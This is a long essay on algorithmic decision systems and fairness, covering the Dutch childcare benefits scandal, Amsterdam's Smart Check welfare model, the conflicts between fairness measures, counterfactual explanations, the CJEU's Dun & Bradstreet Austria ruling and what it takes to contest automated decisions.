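By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to its answers to parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Each receives at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400. These payments come to just over €1.7 billion, but the whole recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion. The operation has also been slow, and the recovery agency had missed 14,083 of the 17,937 deadlines that courts had set for it to decide cases.

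Parents who lost more can claim extra compensation, and the government wants to make an offer to everyone entitled to it by the end of 2027. The foundation that handles many of the claims completes about 300 a month but would need to complete at least 675, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The cost may also rise. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held in an interim judgment that the state had acted unlawfully towards one victim's children and could have foreseen the harm to them, according to Van Arendonk's *Rechter oordeelt* (2026).

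The number of recognised victims does not show how many people the model wrongly flagged. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing internal documents and seven people closely involved, reported that at least 20,000 of those compensated were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) explains that the recovery agency had assumed these parents got no warning letter before their benefit stopped, although records showed that many did. The ministry did not explicitly deny the finding but said nobody could give a number without reassessing every file. If NRC is right, fewer than 24,000 of the recognised victims were actual victims.

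### The model, the law and the officials

A high score led only to a check, but the check could ruin a family because of how the tax authority read the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and those who could not prove they had paid their full share had to repay the entire benefit.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €10,000 and the parent owes €2,000. If she pays only €1,500, leaving €500 unpaid, the all-or-nothing rule requires her to repay the authority the full €10,000. If the repayment were proportional to the unpaid part of the bill, she would owe about €417. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019.

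Officials made matters worse by marking many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, a label that barred them from an ordinary payment plan. They also investigated whole childminding agencies and treated every client as a suspect, so many families got into trouble without the model being involved. Sandra Palmen, now the state secretary in charge of the recovery operation, was a lawyer in the benefits department in 2017. She advised that year that the department had wronged one such group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice.

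Better software alone would not have prevented this scandal. The model made some people, especially foreign parents, more likely to face a check. Removing nationality from it would have ended one form of discrimination, but the next people checked could still have faced the €10,000 demand. With a proportional rule and officials who listened, most families would have faced only some paperwork and a bill of a few hundred euros, even if the model was biased. That would still have been unlawful discrimination, but it would probably not have brought down the government.

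### Why most flags are wrong

Fraud models have another problem that would remain even if the law were lenient and the data clean. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claimants commit fraud, and a model catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the other claimants.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No fraud | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | **1,140** | **8,860** | **10,000** |

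Only 160 of the 1,140 flags are correct, or about one in seven. This is because the base rate, the share of claimants who commit fraud, is low. There are 49 honest claimants for every fraudster, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the honest claimants produces more flags than catching most of the fraudsters.

Catching more fraudsters would barely increase the share of flags that are correct. If the model caught all 200, one flag in six would be correct. Wrongly flagging 1% of honest claimants instead of 10% would raise that share much more, to 62%. Overall accuracy doesn't measure how many flags are correct. The model in the table classifies 89.8% of claimants correctly, but a model that never flagged anyone would get 98% right.

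The model is still useful to an agency with a limited number of inspectors. If the inspectors checked 1,140 claimants at random, they would find about 23 fraudsters instead of 160. Whether the 980 innocent people have a serious complaint depends on what the agency does after flagging them. A request for one missing payslip is a nuisance, but if the agency stops benefits before investigating, 980 honest households lose their income so that it can catch 160 fraudsters.

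### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew this history when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. When someone applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model to do the first screening instead, so that investigators would examine fewer people but find errors in a larger share of their cases. It hoped to spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and save €2.4 million.

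Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together and published their findings in 2025. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city immediately gave the journalists its code and documents. It also ran their tests on data it could not legally share. MIT Technology Review's account appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

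The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, somewhat like the lender's scorecard. Unlike the scorecard's, these contributions come from data and can rise and fall irregularly. An official can therefore see how much each fact added to a person's score. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of known addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and set the threshold at 0.56.

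The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member body of welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. After three meetings, the council's criticism had persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that scoring everybody was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

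The base-rate arithmetic partly supports the council. With 3% fraud and the error rates in the example above, four in five flags would be wrong. But Smart Check was meant to find applications with significant errors of any kind, which are more common than fraud, and caseworkers were already screening every applicant.

### Bias found and corrected

The first test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was biased, although its data did not include nationality. It was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

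The city then tested its caseworkers too, which agencies seldom do. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants with real errors and more to those without them, and did the opposite for Western applicants. This removed nearly all of the gap between the two groups. But it widened the gap between full-time parents and everybody else, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

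### Why measures of fairness conflict

Whether the first model was unfair to foreigners depends on how one counts. Lighthouse Reports applied four common measures to it:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants without errors who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
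| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse in the first three rows, but Dutch applicants fare worse in the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

The measures conflict because the two groups had different base rates. Suppose a model screens two groups of 1,000 people, and 200 people in the first group and 100 in the second have made errors. In both groups it catches 80% of those with errors and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

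- In the first group it flags 160 people correctly and 80 wrongly, so a third of its flags are wrong.
- In the second it flags 80 correctly and 90 wrongly, so more than half are wrong.

Innocent people in both groups run the same risk of being flagged, but a flag is much weaker evidence against someone in the second group. To make flags equally reliable, the city would have to cut wrong flags in the second group from 90 to 40. Innocent people there would then face a 4.4% risk of being flagged, compared with 10% in the first group.

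The general relation follows from the definitions:

risk to an innocent person = (people with errors ÷ people without) × (wrong flags ÷ right flags) × share of errors caught

If the first term differs between two groups, at least one of the others must differ too. An operator can equalise the risk to innocent people and the reliability of flags only by catching a smaller share of the errors in one group than in the other. A perfect model avoids this conflict because it flags no one wrongly. A better model can sometimes narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes slightly too far in saying that narrowing one always widens another. But no imperfect model can close all of them while base rates differ.

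Amsterdam chose to equalise the second row, so that wrongful investigations would fall evenly across groups. This is defensible because investigations do harm, but it is a political choice that statistical tests cannot settle.

The base rates are also doubtful. The figures in the table imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones had applications worth investigating. City staff labelled the applications, and the city admitted that this involved subjective judgement. If staff were stricter with non-Dutch applicants, their bias produced part of the difference in base rates, and a model could satisfy one of these measures perfectly while repeating that bias.

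### The pilot, and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications, this time with consequences for applicants. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the Algorithm Register entry lists April to July.

The model was meant to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and it was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than foreign ones. The journalists found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had not checked for.

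The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half the cases in its training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city could have raised the threshold. Nobody has explained the reversal, though chance may account for some of it because the pilot was small. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged women. A gap at least that large would appear in about one such pilot in six even if the model treated both sexes alike.

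The project team wanted another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council in November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Two readings of the result

On one reading, the safeguards worked. Amsterdam tested the model before relying on it, measured who suffered from its mistakes, and stopped after a few months, whereas the Dutch tax authority and the Australian department behind Robodebt kept using their systems for years. Amsterdam was also unusual in checking for unequal effects. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. In August 2025 the privacy regulator was still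 asking the tax authority for a plan to test its selection tools, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025).

What replaced the model weakens this reading. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals, and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

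The other reading is that scoring people for suspicion is the wrong task, however well it is done. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected before the pilot that equal treatment of migrants as a whole would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain districts. Smaller subgroups leave fewer people to test on, so checks cannot rule out every such bias. He also doubted that it is legitimate to judge citizens by predictions based on other people's past behaviour. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

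This reading is persuasive about what technical corrections can achieve, but less so about the alternatives. As long as welfare has conditions, somebody will check some claims. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, which treated them all alike but was intrusive. Random checks would be fair between groups, but almost everyone checked would be innocent. Caseworkers form suspicions too, and Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council did not defend them. She agreed that the existing system discriminated and said her group had always said so.

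Neither reading supports the claim that a well-made system needs no special remedy. If Amsterdam is a success, it succeeded through testing, openness and an official with the power to stop the project. These are remedies, and they were still needed despite the careful design. If the task itself was wrong, better design could not have fixed it. The Dutch cases suggest that the consequences of a flag deserve at least as much attention as the model that produces it. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model would make mistakes at similar rates, but the people it wrongly flagged would only get a letter about a benefit they could not claim.

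## What an explanation can and cannot give

People who object to hidden decisions usually ask first for transparency. Transparency can mean several things, and an operator can fully provide one of them without helping an applicant who was refused.

### Kinds of transparency

An operator can tell people that it uses software, describe how the software works in general, explain one particular decision, or let outsiders test the system. For the lender's scorecard, with its threshold of 560 points, this would mean:

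| What the lender provides | Example | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A line in the refusal letter stating that software scored the application | Applicants, who cannot ask about a system they have never heard of |
| General explanation | The questions, the points and the threshold | People planning to apply, and critics of the rules |
| Explanation of one decision | This applicant's 440 points, and what would have brought her to 560 | The refused applicant |
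| Outside audit | Access to the card and to the records of all applicants | Regulators, and groups whom the card may treat unfairly |

None of these replaces the others. Amsterdam had to count errors across many cases to learn that Smart Check wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. An explanation of a single flag could not have revealed this. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that ordinary people cannot judge a model's reliability, so experts have to test it and assure everyone else, much as they do in science. But an audit showing that a model is right about 95% of people does not help someone in the other 5%.

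### The smallest change that alters the result

The best-known way to explain a single decision is the counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) as a way round the complexity of modern models. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused her loan because she earns £30,000, and that it would have approved it if she earned £45,000. She can understand this without knowing anything about the model, and the bank does not have to reveal how the model works.

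An ideal explanation of this kind changes the person's data as little as possible. To find it, software searches for altered data that minimises a sum of two penalties, one for missing the desired score and one for moving away from the person's real data:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real data, x′ the altered data, f the model and y′ the desired score. The number λ sets how heavily a missed target counts, and the software raises it until the altered data comes close enough to the target. The distance d adds up the changes to all the items:

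d(x, x′) = sum of (change in each item ÷ typical spread of that item)

The typical spread is the median absolute deviation, which is the median of every person's distance from the median. Dividing by it makes a £1,000 change count for little if incomes vary widely. Measuring distance this way also tends to leave most items unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

The choice of distance greatly affects the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. With a cruder distance that ignored the spread, the explanation for one student raised her grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. With the distance above, it left her grade average unchanged and raised her exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

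The test also exposed discrimination. The explanations for Black students changed their race to white, so the network's predictions evidently depended on race. But the explanations for white students did not change race, even though the same network had graded them. An explanation that doesn't mention race is therefore not evidence that race had no effect on the prediction.

### Two true explanations of one refusal

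As noted earlier, the applicant with 440 points would reach 560 with five years at her address. She would also reach it with no missed payment and 10% of her credit limit in use. Suppose the typical spread among applicants is two years at an address, one missed payment, and 25 percentage points of the credit limit:

| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Five years at the address instead of two | 560 | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 |
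| No missed payment, and 10% of the limit instead of 40% | 560 | 1 ÷ 1 + 30 ÷ 25 = 2.2 |

The lender would give her the explanation about the address. But if the other applicants' years at an address had a typical spread of one instead of two, that distance would double to 3, and she would get the explanation about payments and credit, even though nothing about her or the card had changed.

Both explanations are true, but following one would mean staying at the same address for three years, while following the other would mean paying off debt and waiting for an old missed payment to stop counting. She would also reach 560 by staying one more year and paying off all her credit. This may suit her better, but it is not the smallest change under either assumption about the spread. Wachter and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest giving people several explanations. The method also treats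 each item as independent, but an applicant who moves house for a better-paid job may have more money to pay off debt and will start again at zero years at the new address.

Suppose the lender recorded the missed payment by mistake. The applicant could not learn this from either explanation alone. The one about the address does not mention payments. The one about the missed payment might make her suspicious if she is sure she always paid on time. Wachter and colleagues count this as an advantage of their method, since she might otherwise have to check a very large file without knowing which entries mattered. But she gets this clue only if the search happens to pick the incorrect entry.

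In a similar example from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. As a simpler remedy, they suggest showing people the data on file and asking them to confirm it. On the scorecard, removing the false missed payment would raise the applicant's score only to 500. The lender would still refuse her, but reducing her credit use to 10% would then be enough for approval.

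### Dividing a score among the inputs

Other methods assign each input a share of the result. With a scorecard this takes only subtraction, but the shares depend on whom the applicant is compared with. The table below compares the refused applicant with two other people. Ann has lived at her address for four years, has missed no payments and uses 30% of her credit limit. She scores 600. Beth has lived at her address for two years, has missed no payments and uses 10% of her limit. She scores 560.

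| Item | Points lost compared with Ann | Points lost compared with Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Years at address | 80 | 0 |
| Missed payment | 60 | 60 |
| Credit limit in use | 20 | 60 |
| **Total** | **160** | **120** |

The address explains half of the shortfall in one column and none of it in the other, and the arithmetic is correct in both.

The output of a model learned from data is harder to divide among its inputs, because the effect of one input can depend on the others. SHAP, a popular method, adds the inputs in different orders and averages the difference each one makes. Another method, LIME, explains one prediction at a time. As Centre4Innovation describes it, LIME leaves out randomly chosen parts of the input, such as words in a text, and fits a simple model to imitate the complex one for similar inputs.

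Wachter and colleagues report that simple models of this kind can give widely varying estimates of an input's importance, even when there is only one input. The scorecard, for example, adds no further points for time at an address after five years. For someone who has lived in the same place for six years, a method that tries only small changes will rate time at the address as irrelevant, while one that also tries two years will rate it as very important.

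### Making a system look harmless

An operator with several true explanations can pick the one that suits it. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking", a term they take from Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In one of their examples, an employer's software rejects a man called Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience, but also if he were white. If the employer tells him only about the experience, it gives a true explanation while withholding evidence of discrimination.

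Ruling out discrimination would take many explanations, because a model may favour white men without favouring white people or men in general. With two protected characteristics there are three combinations to check, and with five there are 31.

A developer can also design a model so that explanation methods give misleading results. In 2020, Botty Dimanov and others produced models that conceal unfairness from several explanation methods at once. Methods such as LIME are particularly vulnerable because they test a model on artificial inputs. A dishonest vendor could build a model that detects these inputs and treats them fairly while discriminating against some real applicants.

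Explanations can falsely reassure people even when nobody intends to deceive them. Wachter and colleagues cite a study in which models that mainly used inputs people considered fair were less accurate and produced slightly more racist outcomes. This research shows that an explanation is weak evidence that a decision was sound if the operator chooses it and nobody else checks it. It does not show how often operators mislead applicants in practice.

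### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: a phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, known in the court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency replied that the logic was a trade secret.

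In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency. The agency had told CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although it had supplied nothing more. CK went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to say what the agency should disclose. The expert said it should disclose CK's data, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. It should also disclose a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

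The Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice how much of this CK could demand. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of automated decisions about them. Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that the regulation contained no such binding right. Under the ruling, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" briefly and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation.

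A complex formula alone fails this test, and so does a detailed description of every step, because neither is short and clear enough for her to understand. The judges reasoned that people need to understand a decision before they can state their view of it or contest it. A company cannot escape the duty by saying that its system is complicated. The CJEU added that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

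Such a statement could satisfy the duty without revealing a false entry, as the scorecard shows. The CJEU dealt with wrong data under a different GDPR right, the right to see the data a company holds about you. CK would therefore need to use both rights, one to learn which data mattered and the other to check whether that data was correct.

The judges ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A country cannot decide the outcome in advance, so the judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

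This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves the affected person dependent on someone else to check the explanation. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 but cannot verify it. CK had stronger grounds for doubt than most people, because the score the agency sent her contradicted the refusal, and the CJEU said the agency had to explain the difference. Someone given a false but consistent explanation would have little reason to go to court. Court cases can also be slow, and more than five years passed between the first ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment.

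### Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation

The CJEU was interpreting a regulation, but whether people are owed explanations regardless of the law is a moral question. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes the most influential argument that they are. She holds that a right must protect an important and widespread interest from a real threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only a tolerable burden.

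Vredenburgh is concerned with people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", their ability to act for themselves within institutions. They need to be able to influence the rules, plan their lives around them, and get mistakes corrected. Kafka's Josef K., whom the authorities arrest and execute without telling him the charge, can do none of these things. Vredenburgh argues that power over people is legitimate and fair only if they can do them, at least in institutions they cannot realistically avoid, including private ones that control access to important goods. Her argument also applies to human bureaucracies, so it does not depend on showing that software is worse than people.

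She uses the case of Kyle Behm, the rejected job applicant, to answer the objection that evidence of wrongdoing would be enough. Behm had some evidence because a friend told him he had scored "red" on the personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and complained to the regulator. Most applicants have no such father, and they can't tell whether an employer's reasons are bad unless they know why it thinks the test matters.

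A simple explanation may be too vague to use, and one fitted to each person's circumstances may be too expensive to provide. Vredenburgh would therefore require only the general rules, the main reasons for them, and the kinds of behaviour that tend to lead to a good result. She borrows Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing a system's general rules, knowing how its code carries them out, and knowing how it produced one particular output, and she requires only the first. Experts, like the caseworkers in welfare offices, would help people apply the rules to their own cases for free.

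Robodebt supports Vredenburgh's view that explaining a system's general rules can be enough. Once campaigners had publicised the averaging method, recipients could recognise the mistake in their own debts without a personal explanation. But Robodebt was unusually simple, and a neural network may have no short set of rules that describes it accurately. Vredenburgh accepts that the right to an explanation would then rule out systems whose rules people cannot learn to follow, if the stakes are high and the decision imposes harm or withholds something people are entitled to. She would allow vaguer explanations for benefits that people merely compete for, such as jobs.

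### The case against such a right

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that opaque systems can provide the explanations this argument needs. A useful explanation has to identify what made a difference to the decision, and for many purposes it must also give reasons. Taylor thinks such explanations are difficult or even impossible to extract, and would judge systems by their outcomes instead.

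Counterfactual explanations weaken the first part of this objection, because software can identify what made a difference even if nobody understands the model. But they don't supply reasons. An applicant who learns that five years at an address would have been enough still doesn't know why a lender should care how long she has lived there. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that people who want to challenge decisions need systems whose decisions can be justified, and that pursuing transparency instead would be a mistake. Vredenburgh could agree with much of this, since she also asks for the reasons behind a rule rather than an account of how the system works.

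Checking outcomes is the right way to look for unfairness between groups, although pooled results can hide it, as the pymetrics records showed. Outcomes are a poor guide to whether the system made a mistake in an individual case.

Another objection is that a right to an explanation would benefit few people. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think such cases "too rare and scattered" to support a right. This is partly a question of fact, and the evidence is mixed. Patients win most Medicare Advantage appeals, presumably without learning how any software worked, so people can correct many errors by other means. But people who don't know why they lost may never appeal, and their cases would not appear in any count.

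Some critics also complain of a double standard, since few institutions explain human decisions in as much detail. Vredenburgh replies that reasons are already legally required in many settings. American lenders, for example, must give the principal reasons when they refuse credit. The complaint is stronger against demands to reveal a model's inner workings than against her request for rules and reasons.

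Seth Lazar, as Taylor reports his view, bases the duty to explain on a different interest: when someone exercises power on other people's authority, those people must be able to find out whether the power is legitimate and properly used. On this view, citizens are owed an account of a welfare agency's software even if the software never scores them, and a private letter to each claimant would not be enough.

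### Letting people ask their own questions

Even an accurate counterfactual explanation can be useless to someone without the right knowledge. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is a vegan. This is reasonable for most vegans, whose diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. It is true that the model would have predicted a low risk if he ate meat, but this explanation helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern doesn't fit him.

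Counterfactual explanations are better suited to helping a person get a better decision next time, known as recourse, than to helping her contest the last one. Recourse requires explanations about things she can change, such as debt, while contesting a decision often requires information about things she cannot, such as race or age. An operator that offers one explanation for both purposes will usually fail at one of them.

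Huang and Grote therefore propose that affected people should put their own questions to the model. Kenji could ask what would have happened if he were white, so the employer could no longer choose which explanation he received. A caseworker who knew the subject and had seen earlier disputes would help him decide what to ask.

The number of questions would need a limit, because answers can reveal the model or other people's private data. With the scorecard, someone could work out every weight from four answers if she saw her real score and her score after changing each of the three items in turn. She would miss only the five-year limit on address points. A complex model would take far more questions to copy, so a limit on questions would protect it better.

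Vredenburgh quotes Vi Simpson, an Indiana state senator, on the loss of caseworkers when the state automated its welfare offices. Before then, people who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" could call their caseworker and find out which document or signature was missing. Employing caseworkers to answer those calls would probably cost more than the software.

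## What it takes to contest a decision

A decision is contestable only if the person it affects has a practical way to get it reversed. A caseworker who tells a claimant which signature is missing has explained the refusal, but the claimant gets her benefit back only if somebody accepts the signed form and reverses the decision.

### Explanation, recourse and contestability

An explanation gives the applicant with 440 points the lender's reasons for refusing her. Recourse gives her a way to reach 560 next time, on the basis that the refusal was correct and she is the one who must change. To contest the refusal, she would argue that the lender should change its decision because it should have accepted her in the first place. For example, her file may say she has lived at her address for two years when she has lived there for five.

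Recourse usually benefits both sides, since the lender gains a better customer. But a challenge may cost the operator money or expose it to a lawsuit, so the operator has less reason to help. Huang and Grote therefore distinguish between the evidence needed to make an operator review a decision and the evidence needed to make it reverse one. They ask only for the first, which must show a serious possibility of error. This is sensible because affected people seldom have the records they would need to prove more.

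### What counts as a wrong decision

"Wrong" can mean two things here, and Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give each a formal definition. Suppose a lender wants to lend to everyone who will repay. Let y be 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would not. The lender cannot observe y, so it estimates the probability of repayment and lends if the estimate exceeds a threshold τ. There are then three decisions to compare:

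- the decision the lender would make if it knew the future: y
- the decision the true facts support: lend if p(x) > τ
- the decision the lender actually makes: lend if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here x stands for the true facts about the applicant and p(x) for the real probability that someone with those facts repays. The lender has only the facts on file, x̃, and its model's estimate, p̂.

Suppose the approval threshold τ is 80%. People with this applicant's true record repay 85% of the time, but her file contains a false missed payment, so the model estimates 70%. Her true record supports approval, so she has grounds to contest the refusal even if she would later have lost her job and defaulted. An applicant with a truly bad record who would have repaid has a different complaint, because the refusal was wrong in the first sense but neither the file nor the model contained a mistake.

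Both definitions hold the lender to its own aims. They don't cover an applicant who thinks that 80% is too strict, or that the model discriminates. The paper accepts that people can contest decisions on such grounds too, but leaves those grounds aside.

Explanations are weak evidence of either kind of error. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. That seems absurd to her. Even if her intuition is correct, the conflict shows only that the model errs somewhere near her case. It may be wrong about people who ask for more and right about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for three popular methods, including counterfactual explanations and LIME.

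They recommend three other kinds of evidence. One is wrong data, which counts if correcting it would change the outcome. To find out, the applicant has to see her file and have the lender rerun the model with the corrected data.

Another ground for contesting a decision is a relevant fact that was missing from the model's input. For example, a student may have dated drafts of an essay that software flagged for cheating. No model has been trained to weigh such drafts, so a person has to judge them.

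The last kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make some arbitrary choices in training, and different choices would have produced other models that pass the same tests. Suppose the lender trains ten of these, and seven refuse the applicant while three accept her. Seven are wrong if she should get the loan, and three are wrong if she should not, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues count this disagreement among the evidence that can justify a reversal. It seems a better reason to review the decision than to reverse it, since most of the models still refuse her.

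### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes what he calls evidentiary rights. Before going to court, a person could check the data behind a decision, compare her treatment with that of similar people, and test whether different data would have changed the result. She would have 30 days to ask for access and could submit up to 50 altered versions of her case. The operator would have to run them on the version of the model that made the decision, but would not have to reveal how the model works.

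In one example, hiring software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the threshold of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. Because the new score crosses the threshold, she can appeal, and the employer has to justify the difference. She could also appeal if a change that ought not to matter moved her by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than 5 if she was already close to the threshold.

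An employer could not defend itself by saying that a recruiter made the final choice. It would still have to explain why the score changed so much or, if the score did not influence the recruiter, why it uses the software.

The employer might challenge Maria's apparently conclusive result by arguing that the software reacted to an inconsistency, because a 2011 graduation date doesn't fit a career that began in the 1990s. People can reasonably disagree about which changes should have no effect on the outcome. Stewart proposes that regulators define the permitted tests and that whoever hears the appeal decide disputed cases.

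### What past court cases show

Stewart also reviewed 168 legal cases about automated decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. He counted a case as a success if it produced a judgment or court order for the claimant, a finding by a regulator, or a settlement of at least $50,000. Claimants who had some evidence about how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, compared with 1 of 11 for those who had none.

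The quality of the operator's explanation made no visible difference. Among claimants with evidence, the success rate was 94% both for those who had received detailed reasons and for those who had received none. The four claimants who had detailed reasons but no evidence all lost.

A US federal regulator could compare results across applicants to the tutoring company iTutorGroup and show that its software filtered out older people. The company settled for $365,000. By contrast, Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, could not find out how a risk score used at his sentencing weighed the facts about him, and the state's supreme court upheld the score's use.

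Six of the claimants who had evidence still lost to online platforms, because American law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

These figures cannot show how much a new right would help. Stewart says the pattern almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, since lawyers turn down claims they cannot prove. His coding may also have skewed the results. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access to evidence if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general, so some cases may count as having evidence because they were strong. The sample also includes published enforcement actions, which regulators tend to bring when they expect to win, and he classified every case alone. The better argument for the right is that it is fair, because a person who has to prove an error needs some way to find it.

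### The steps of a challenge

Evidence is only one of the things a challenge requires, and earlier cases show what happens when others are missing.

| What the person needs | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|
| Notice that software was involved | Most applicants in the Workday case cannot tell whether it scored them |
| Reasons | Danny Mekić heard of his restriction from readers, and X explained it only after he sued |
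| Evidence | CK could not check a credit score whose logic was a trade secret |
| A reviewer able to overrule | A compliance officer spotted Robodebt's error but could not stop the scheme |
| A deadline | Young won her appeal in Indiana the day after she died |
| Correction for others | An Australian tribunal's ruling against income averaging settled one debt and stayed unpublished |

A challenge must get through these six steps in order, so a system that does fairly well at each can still do badly overall. If each step worked for 80% of the people who reached it, only 26% of challenges would get through all six.

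A short deadline for contesting a decision can shut out people who are ill or need advice, while the operator may have no deadline. A benefits agency could keep paying claimants until their appeals end. This would protect them from delay better than a deadline for the agency would, but the agency would lose money on payments that turn out to be wrong and can't be recovered.

### Drivers against Uber and Ola

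The best-documented attempt to go through these steps began with drivers for two ride-hailing companies, Uber and Ola. Uber closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the messages to three of them gave no specific details. Software that applied dozens of rules had flagged the drivers. Uber said two members of its risk team then made the decision and had to look at other facts as well as the software's output.

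In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as human intervention because both employees had to agree (WageIndicator's *March 2021*). In a separate judgment that month, it ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation, according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021).

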